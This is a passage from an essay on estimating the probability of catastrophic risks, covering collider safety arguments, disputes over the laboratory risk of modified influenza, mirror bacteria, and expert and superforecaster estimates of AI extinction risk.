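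where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose that a report puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion, that the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about 1 in a million. That is 1,000 times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the second term. Making the report's own estimate a billion times smaller would hardly change the total.

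A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. The strangelet argument by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Kent's own paper misstated one of Brookhaven's limits by a factor of two, and he did not correct it until 2015.

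Errors can also hide real danger. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American weapon designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual explosion was 15 megatons because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients.

A second argument for safety helps if it would still hold when the first fails. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for building their case from layers of such arguments. But two arguments can fail for the same reason, as two reactor pumps can. Kent warned that the evidence from cosmic rays depends partly on the theories it is supposed to support.

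### The number that only physics can supply

The weak point of the calculation is its last number, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. The table keeps the other two numbers fixed.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

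Ord and colleagues chose 1 in 1,000 as an illustration of the chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, and concede that we have "very little idea" of the right value for the LHC. Retraction statistics don't help, because they measure how often papers are wrong, not how often disaster follows. Nor can anyone estimate the chance from past cases, because nobody would have survived to record one that ended the world.

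A mistake in a safety argument does not make a machine dangerous, just as a mistake in calculating lottery odds does not make a ticket more likely to win. The Brookhaven committee similarly wrote that the assumptions under which the evidence from cosmic rays fails, even if true, "would not make dangerous strangelet production at RHIC more likely".

The consequences also depend on the flaw. An error in counting cosmic rays might weaken a limit tenfold and change nothing else. If Hawking was wrong about black holes evaporating, one safety argument fails, but a disaster would still require that the LHC can make black holes, that they lose their charge, and that the argument from white dwarfs is wrong too. It takes knowledge of physics to judge how likely these conditions are and whether one makes another more likely.

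Without such knowledge, a precise figure may be worthless. Kent recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, thought Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

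Still, anyone who accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, and wants the total risk below 1 in a billion, has to argue that the chance of disaster if it is flawed is below one in a million. Ord and colleagues were right that the safety reports had not made such an argument. They wanted an interdisciplinary group with expertise beyond theoretical physics to do this work, but did not suggest excluding physicists. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent had proposed that one team make the case for safety and another look for flaws in it. The second team would need people who could follow all 30 steps of the strangelet argument, and someone who would recognise that a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth is too high.

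## Laboratory-made influenza viruses: two estimates of the same risk

The dispute over laboratory-made influenza viruses accidentally produced something close to Kent's two teams. The two sides published calculations in the journal *mBio* within six weeks of each other, then checked each other's figures.

The viruses were variants of H5N1 bird flu, which rarely passes from one person to another but by 2014 had killed nearly 60% of the people with confirmed infections. Around 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin made variants that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for people. The researchers hoped to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic, but critics feared that an accident with one of these variants would start one.

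*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (2025) reports that in January 2012 the flu researchers defended the safety of their work but agreed to pause it for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments of this kind on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, pending a risk assessment.

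### An infection rate times a chance of spread

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who worked at a center for health security, supported the funding pause and offered a sample calculation. They knew how epidemics spread, but they were not describing a laboratory of their own.

They began with accident reports from American laboratories that handle especially dangerous pathogens. Over about 2,044 laboratory-years, workers at biosafety level 3, the second strictest of four levels, caught four infections. That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Models of flu outbreaks gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would set off worldwide spread. The chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year is then between

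0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012

or roughly 0.01% to 0.1%. The 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, because nobody had published separate figures, so the infection rate at level 3 was probably higher.

A second set of records, from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, shows three infections in 634,500 hours of work at its own level 3 laboratories, or about one per 100 full-time worker-years. At that rate, a laboratory with ten full-time workers would have about a 9% chance of an infection each year, more than 40 times the first figure. As with reactors, the estimate depends heavily on the reference class.

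Lipsitch and Inglesby also estimated the deaths from a pandemic. If a pandemic infects 24% to 38% of 7 billion people and kills 1% to 60% of those infected, it kills between 17 million and 1.6 billion. The paper gives 2 million to 1.4 billion. The 2 million is probably a slip, because the paper's minimum of 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year fits 17 million.

### Fouchier's chain

Fouchier objected that these records did not reflect the precautions in his laboratory. His staff handled the viruses only inside airtight cabinets, through gloves fitted to the front, and worked in pairs when handling animals. The staff were vaccinated against H5N1, and after any suspected exposure they took an antiviral drug and then went into quarantine. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he assigned each precaution a number and multiplied these numbers together to estimate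 the risk.

He used the same accident reports but noted that none of the infections involved a virus. He therefore put the infection rate for viruses below 1 in 70,000 worker-years. Ten people had access to his laboratory.

| Step | 2014 estimate | 2015 estimate | Basis of the 2015 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker catches an infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | Below 0.014% | Accident records |
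| Sealed cabinets, training, work in pairs | Not included | × 0.1 | Knowledge of the facility, but an assumed effect |
| Vaccination | Not included | × 0.35 | Studies of flu vaccines |
| Antiviral drug after exposure | Not included | × 0.2 | Studies of treatment |
| One infection spreads worldwide | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60% | Outbreak models |
| Vaccinated, treated worker sheds less virus | Not included | × 0.01 | Assumption, drawing on studies |
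| Quarantine | Not included | × 0.01 | The facility's rules, but an assumed effect |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | Not included | × 0.5 | Ferret experiments, but an assumed effect |
| **Chance per laboratory-year** | **0.01% to 0.1%** | **1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion** | |

Fouchier multiplied correctly and concluded that an infection would occur and then spread "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years". He pointed out that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

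The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. Different readings of the accident reports account for a factor of 14, and the precautions against infection account for a factor of about 140. The remaining 20,000 comes from the last three factors, two of which are each a round 100. Without those two, his estimate would have been about once in 3 million years.

### Safeguards that fail together

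In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby examined each of Fouchier's factors. By the rule of three, his starting limit should have been 3 in 70,000, not 1 in 70,000. The limit was also too low because he left out infections with bacteria but included the people who worked with bacteria in the total. Many workers in the accident reports had already been vaccinated or promptly treated, so his separate factor for vaccines and drugs counted their benefit twice. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated from clinical studies that vaccination and treatment would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. They called the factor of 10 for the cabinets and training "arbitrary".

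Multiplying the factors also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. The drug, the quarantine and much of the reduction in shedding all depend on someone noticing the exposure. If nobody does, they fail together, which makes an unnoticed exposure a common-cause failure like the flood at Fukushima. Lipsitch and Inglesby quote a review that found that investigators could not identify a direct cause for most laboratory infections.

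Suppose that nobody notices one exposure in ten. Before the drug, Fouchier's chance of an infection is 5 in 10 million per worker-year, or 5 in a million for the whole laboratory. At the top of his range, an infection has a 30% chance of spreading if we keep his allowance for ferret adaptation and drop the reduction in shedding. The chance of an unnoticed infection that spreads is

0.000005 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.00000015

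per year, or about once in 7 million years. That is 5,000 times his figure, although nine exposures in ten still meet every safeguard.

Some accidents bypass the laboratory's safeguards. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported three incidents in which staff moved dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated. The people who received it had no reason to take the same precautions. If such a mistake had even a one-in-a-million chance per year of infecting someone outside Fouchier's laboratory, it could add 20,000 times the risk he calculated. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited the argument of Ord and his co-authors that a tiny calculated probability means little if the calculation has a larger chance of being wrong.

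They also found it odd that Fouchier now described the virus as poorly suited to people, since in 2011 he had called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". If results in ferrets are a poor guide to people, the experiments are less useful as well as less risky. Suppose only a quarter of the variants that spread among ferrets would be dangerous to people. The risk would fall to a quarter, which is still high on their figures, but health officials who used the results to pick out threatening natural strains would be wrong three times in four.

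### Whose accidents do the records describe?

Fouchier's main complaint still holds against most of this. Allowing for unnoticed exposures raises his estimate to once in 7 million years, which is still about 8,000 times lower than the top of the 2014 range. The accident reports cover hundreds of other laboratories, many of which worked with bacteria. In ordinary level 3 laboratories, people work at cabinets with open fronts, and it would be surprising if a sealed box made no difference. Lipsitch and Inglesby had themselves said that laboratories like his might be safer, and left impartial assessors to decide by how much.

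Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation tried accepting Fouchier's infection rate. In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (2015), he applied the rate of one in a million per laboratory-year to 30 laboratories working for ten years:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

If an infection has a 10% chance of causing a pandemic, and a pandemic would kill 140 million people, the expected toll is 4,200 deaths. Klotz thought no ethics board would approve such a project. But his 10% does not account for anything Fouchier had written about quarantine and shedding. With Fouchier's estimate of the chance of spread, the expected toll is about one death, so the result depends almost entirely on the two factors of 100.

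Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, answered that little more than a handful of laboratories did this work, all with rigorous precautions, and that Klotz had offered no better numbers for those precautions. He also conceded to Lipsitch and Inglesby that the factor of 10 was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the strains, and that biosafety measures could not stop someone from stealing a virus.

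These experiments have not caused a pandemic, but that is too little evidence to choose between the estimates. Even if the risk were 0.1% per laboratory-year, the chance of no pandemic in 100 laboratory-years would be about 90%.

Fouchier knew things about his building that no accident report contained, but he handled probabilities badly. He treated a count of zero as a low rate and guesses as conservative values. This is good evidence for the weak reading of the carpenter passage but poor evidence for the strong one, because his critics' best points were about how much less infectious vaccines and drugs make people and how samples leave a laboratory.

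### The Gryphon study

Gryphon Scientific, a policy-analysis firm, wrote the government's assessment. According to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded the firm a $1.1 million contract, and its report was 1,001 pages long.

Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, explains how his team combined the two kinds of evidence. The team used fault trees, as in a reactor study, to model the ways a virus could get out of containment. It then used outbreak models to estimate whether an infection would escape local control and how many people it would harm. Where published data ran out, the team interviewed only laboratory researchers about details such as how often they did an experiment and how they made samples safe, because only the people doing the work knew these details.

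Laboratory workers could not say how often they made mistakes. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk of Laboratory Accidents*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) report that human error was the main source of risk. In one set of scenarios, an exhaust fan was about 30 times less likely to fail than a worker was to respond wrongly to the alarm. Yet the team found only one source of error rates measured in a biological workplace, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota, and took most of its rates from aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no complete record of laboratory accidents, and no one knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had.

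NIH had asked for the absolute risk, but the team felt it could estimate only relative risks, such as how much more dangerous a modified virus was than a natural one. Ritterson and Casagrande wanted a national database that included near misses. They pointed to aviation, where regulators set one up after a 1974 crash near Washington killed 92 people. Another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same accident a few weeks earlier, but the rest of the industry had not been warned.

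A draft of the report did include a rough estimate of the absolute risk, which Klotz (2015) quotes in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*. Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 laboratories, mostly working on seasonal flu, over 20 years. If three infections had gone unnoticed, the 100 laboratories together might cause a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz suspected there had been more than three, because a worker with mild flu would probably assume they had caught it elsewhere.

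He then used Gryphon's numbers for enhanced bird flu. An infection rate of 0.0045% per laboratory-year, which assumes precautions like those for SARS, and a 0.4% chance that an infection becomes a pandemic give

0.000045 × 0.004 = 0.00000018

or about 1 in 5.6 million per laboratory-year. This is at least 500 times lower than the 2014 estimate and about 6,000 times higher than Fouchier's. At 90 million deaths per pandemic, it still amounts to about 16 expected deaths per laboratory each year. Klotz argued that the true figure was probably 50 times higher, because Gryphon had counted the start of a local outbreak as a separate hurdle.

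These figures depend on three infections that nobody observed, so they do not settle the dispute. But they show that analysts who took both the accident history and the safeguards seriously could reach an estimate far from either published one.

### From a pause to a ban

The government ended the funding pause in 2017 and began reviewing proposals one at a time. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to suspend or review research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function". The resulting policy came out in July 2026. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called it the first explicit federal prohibition on such work (Salgado 2026, *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*).

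*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese account of the policy, reports that the policy bars federal money for seven kinds of research, including work that could make a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading immunity. A laboratory's estimate of its own risk no longer matters for these kinds of research. The policy covers all pathogens, and an independent committee will review projects that might fall under the ban, rather than the agency that funds them. Violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Regulating privately funded research would require a new law.

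The 40 projects that agencies suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. The outcome depends largely on guidance that agencies had 120 days to write. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed biosafety rules that would extend its current oversight of work with recombinant and synthetic DNA to all biohazards.

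### Mirror bacteria

The July 2026 policy also bars federal funding for research on "mirror life". Some of the people who had hoped to build it had made its danger public themselves. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. For example, DNA is right-handed, and proteins consist of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would have all of these reversed.

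In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria, without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, as do many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. The scientists argued that a mirror bacterium might escape much of this control, spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They thought that making one was at least a decade away. One of them, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that goal.

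The warning follows the same rule as *The Precautionary Principle*. It gives no probability of disaster, but says that the harm could be global and irreversible, and puts the burden of proving safety on anyone who wants to go ahead. But each step in the argument is biological. A probabilist could have worked out what follows if a microbe has no natural enemies, but not that a mirror bacterium might be such a microbe. Knowing how to build one was not enough to recognize this either, and the group included immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists as well as synthetic biologists.

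Builders may find it easier to raise such an alarm early. Adamala and her colleagues gave up something that did not yet exist, whereas Fouchier was defending a working laboratory, its staff and ten years of experiments.

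## Artificial intelligence: forecasters and AI researchers

Like the scientists who hoped to make mirror bacteria, many AI researchers have warned that their own work could be dangerous, but they disagree widely about how dangerous. Nobody can estimate the risk by counting past AI catastrophes, as Lipsitch and Inglesby did with laboratory infections, so the best-known estimates come from asking people. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and skilled forecasters how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, and paid them to try to persuade one another.

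### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general, and about 30 of them answered as AI specialists. The other 89 were superforecasters, whom the organizers chose for their accurate records in earlier tournaments. Most superforecasters have no special knowledge of the subject. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name, was one of the organizers.

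Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them with a team from their own group, either specialists or superforecasters, before joining a team that mixed the two. Finally, they considered another team's arguments. The organizers gave prizes for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The organizers needed a different way to reward forecasts about 2050 or 2100 because, as Scott Alexander points out in *The Extinction Tournament*, nobody can collect a prize if the world ends. They used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other specialists and superforecasters will say, and the closest predictions score best. This rewards accuracy only if careful people tend to converge on the truth.

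Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts. "Extinction" includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, and a "catastrophe" kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
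| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, higher than their estimate for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, much lower than their estimate for AI. Both groups nevertheless gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risk.

### Why the arguments changed so few minds

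It would not take very strong evidence to move a superforecaster from 0.38% to the specialists' 3%. By Bayes' rule, the evidence would have to be about eight times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't, and a good medical test can provide evidence that strong. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts.

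Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because no result would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. A simpler explanation is that both sides already knew the main arguments, so those arguments gave them no new evidence.

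The format also hindered discussion. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hasty notes, and waits of more than a week for a reply. Another had wanted calls to examine the disagreements. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

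The specialists were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement work on existential risk, and people often enter the field because they are already worried. The specialists' higher estimates may therefore partly reflect who chose to become a specialist.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, seemed to support the lower estimates. The top fifth of AI specialists gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the specialists overall, but that fifth was only five people. The superforecasters scored better than the specialists mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and Hadshar notes that they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts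 together.

The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The worried group gave weight to cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out a less intelligent one, and the skeptics to how slowly large changes usually happen. These are different reference classes, and neither knowledge of AI nor of probability settles which is better.

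### The questions that time has answered

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group gave to the results AI later achieved. The first three rows cover standard language-model tests of mathematics, general academic knowledge and reading comprehension.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
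|---|---|---|
| Score reached on the MATH test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on the MMLU test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on the QuALITY test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. If the four outcomes were independent, the specialists' probability for all four together would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to a single observation, to which the specialists gave two to four times as high a probability as the superforecasters did.

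The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They may have known more about AI than the superforecasters, or just been more optimistic about technology.

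Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individuals in neither group beat the two simple rules of assuming nothing will change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants had given higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the results so far give almost no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk.

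The fact that superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress doesn't mean they should now adopt the specialists' figure, because most of the disagreement was about what would happen after advanced AI arrived. Another survey asked both groups to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would arrive by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Even if the superforecasters had been certain that such AI was coming, their estimate would have remained below the specialists' original 2%.

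### Newer forecasts

The institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. In late summer 2025 it asked them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The median expert said 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030, according to the panel's *Wave 2* report (2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

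These figures are only partly forecasts of what AI can do. Some panelists gave low numbers because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which they thought ruled out the early dates however good AI became. Others doubted that current AI could do creative mathematics at all.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from that spring. One question asked respondents to forecast the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes 80% of the time, as measured by the evaluator METR. The highest figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

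By this point the superforecasters, who had been the more cautious group, expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimates of AI's importance by about twice as much as the experts had. Their record of changing their minds when results come in is a strength, but it helps little in forecasting extinction, because there are no earlier results to learn from unless someone can say which events should count as signs of it.

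### Do forecasters beat specialists?

The belief that skilled generalists forecast better than specialists comes in large part from one comparison. In the early 2010s, Tetlock's team won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. According to many accounts, his superforecasters beat professional analysts with access to classified information by 30%.

In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin traced the 30% figure to a study that had no superforecaster-only group. The study combined forecasts from a much larger pool of people, gave more weight to those with good records, and pushed the result closer to 0% or 100%. The analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market, where people trade on outcomes. When the forecasters also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts. Part of the 30% difference therefore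 came from a better way of combining forecasts.

The analysts may not have been specialists in what they were predicting, either. One commenter on the review pointed out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the ruble.

Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies that compared forecasters with experts, and only one, then unpublished, that compared a crowd of each. In that study, the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. Leech and Yagudin suggested that knowledge of the subject might matter more in a technical field such as machine learning, but gave this only a 40% chance. The AI results in the tournament are consistent with that possibility, but the specialists' general optimism about technology could also explain them.

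This evidence only weakly supports the strong reading of the carpenter passage. Superforecasters without training in a subject can match specialists on many questions, but they do so by reading what specialists have written. In the tournament they also had specialists on their teams.

### Taleb against the superforecasters

Even if we should ask experts in probability, we have to choose which ones, because two of the most prominent schools disagree about whether forecasting tournaments are useful for judging extreme risks. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) called the use of tournaments for such risks a "masquerade".

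Their objection concerns the difference between the chance of passing a threshold and the size of the loss. A tournament might ask whether a pandemic will kill more than a million people. Anyone preparing for pandemics also needs to know how many more than a million might die. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the expected loss from events above a threshold *K* as

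*K* × P(*X* > *K*) + ∫ P(*X* > *x*) d*x*

where the integral runs from *K* upward. The first term is the tournament's probability multiplied by the threshold. The second covers everything beyond it, and with a fat tail it can be much larger.

Suppose the chance of a pandemic with more than a million deaths is exactly 1%, and that above a million the chance of exceeding *x* deaths falls in proportion to 1/*x*^α. α is called the tail index, and a smaller index means a fatter tail. In the table, no pandemic can kill more than 8 billion people.

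| Tail index | Expected deaths from pandemics above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 3 | 15,000 |
| 1.5 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 million |

Every row has the same 1% chance, so a forecaster with a perfect record on the yes-or-no question could still be wrong about expected deaths by a factor of more than 100. Taleb's side estimates that the tail index for pandemics is below 1. Past averages don't help in such cases. Even with a tail index of about 1.13, one would need 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average as reliably as one could with 30 observations from a thin-tailed distribution.

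The mathematics is right, and it matters for pandemics and wars, but much less for the extinction question. Under the tournament's definition, extinction leaves at most 5,000 survivors, so a worse outcome could kill few additional people and the second term almost vanishes. The expected number of present-day deaths is then the probability times the population, which is the calculation Kent made for the collider. Taleb's strongest argument against tournaments is therefore weakest when applied to the extinction probability, the figure people quote most often.

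Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, answered that their program was never meant to measure extreme losses. It aimed to help intelligence analysts with questions that would resolve soon and had roughly a 10% to 90% chance of resolving yes. They also argued that better forecasts and precautions against disaster complement each other. They used signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well people can tell real threats from false ones and how readily they choose to sound an alarm.

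In their illustration, an ordinary forecaster who wants to catch 84% of real threats must accept false alarms in 67% of the cases where there is no threat. A superforecaster can catch the same share with false alarms in 50% of those cases. Someone like Taleb, who fears ruin, would choose to catch 99% of threats, which would raise the false-alarm rate to 96% for the ordinary forecaster and 90% for the superforecaster. How many threats to catch is a choice about values, which forecasting skill does not settle. Skill also makes less difference at the more cautious setting, where it lowers the false-alarm rate by 6 percentage points instead of 17.

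Tetlock and colleagues' best argument is about false alarms. Taleb's side accepts that some claims of ruin are frivolous, but somebody has to separate these from the serious ones. Otherwise anyone who can imagine a worst case could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Separating them requires judging how likely each claim is, even if nobody writes down a number. Taleb and his co-authors faced the same problem with modified crops, where they needed to know which harms could spread.

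In return, they conceded that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of superforecasting methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how rare an event must be before the benefits disappear. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already called tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk. The 2022 tournament was partly meant to test whether new incentives could fix this.

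Taleb and colleagues replied that they still saw no practical benefit. A better estimate of the chance of conflict in the South China Sea, 17% instead of 15%, would probably not change any decision, but Tetlock and colleagues had a better example. A president who learned in the fall of 2019 that the chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10% would have had good reason to buy masks.

### Numbers without a frequency or a theory

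In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject estimates like those from the tournament for a different reason. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by counting similar past events or by deriving it from a reliable theory. Both are possible for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's size to its energy, so they can estimate how often a very large one will strike. There are no similar events and no such theory for extinction caused by AI, so any estimate of its probability is a guess, however thoughtful.

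A quarter of the AI specialists put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. These quartiles differ by a factor of 48, while the medians of the specialists and the superforecasters differ by a factor of eight. You can therefore infer rather little about someone's estimate from the fact that they are an AI specialist.

The wording of the question can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. The odds version may also have included examples of very unlikely events, which would have lowered the answers. A member of the institute's staff said the size of the effect surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among people used to working with probabilities. It would have to be much smaller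 for the difference between 0.38% and 3% to be meaningful.

A good record on other questions may not show whose estimate of a rare risk to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor describe two imaginary forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster overstates every risk below 1%, perhaps by a factor of ten thousand. If the two answered different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, each would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions for us to be 95% sure that the better one would score higher.

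Much of the difficulty comes from giving forecasters and AI researchers different questions. If both groups answer the same ones, as people in a tournament do, about 100,000 questions should be enough with the same scoring rule. That is still hundreds of times more than the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, so the objection holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and some scoring rules set no limit on the penalty for calling something impossible that then happens. Both groups in the tournament underestimated the likelihood of fast AI progress, which could suggest that the figures are too low. But someone who underestimates AI's progress can still overestimate the harm it will do.

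They don't object to such forecasts as research, but they do object when governments use them to justify burdensome restrictions, for example on publishing AI models openly, because the people who bear the burden are entitled to reasons and a guess isn't a reason. This is a fair demand, but a government that declines to act is also relying on a guess, and Tetlock's argument about hidden probabilities applies to it too.

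### Separating ignorance from chance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes asking experts for more than one number. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One-third of the sides you have seen have stars, so 1/3 is a reasonable probability of rolling a star. But you have firm evidence of a star on only one of the six sides, and as many as four could have one.

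Lohn calls the 1/6 the Belief in a star and the 4/6 its Plausibility, terms from an existing branch of mathematics. The gap between them represents ignorance. If you saw the hidden sides, both numbers would equal the probability.

For AI, an expert would divide 100% into evidence for catastrophe (*C*), evidence against it (*N*) and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability as

*C*/(*C* + *N*)

so very different states of knowledge can produce the same figure. An expert with *C* = 25% and *N* = 75% gives a probability of 25% and claims to know everything relevant. One with *C* = 0.1% and *N* = 0.3% also gives 25%, but is 99.6% ignorant.

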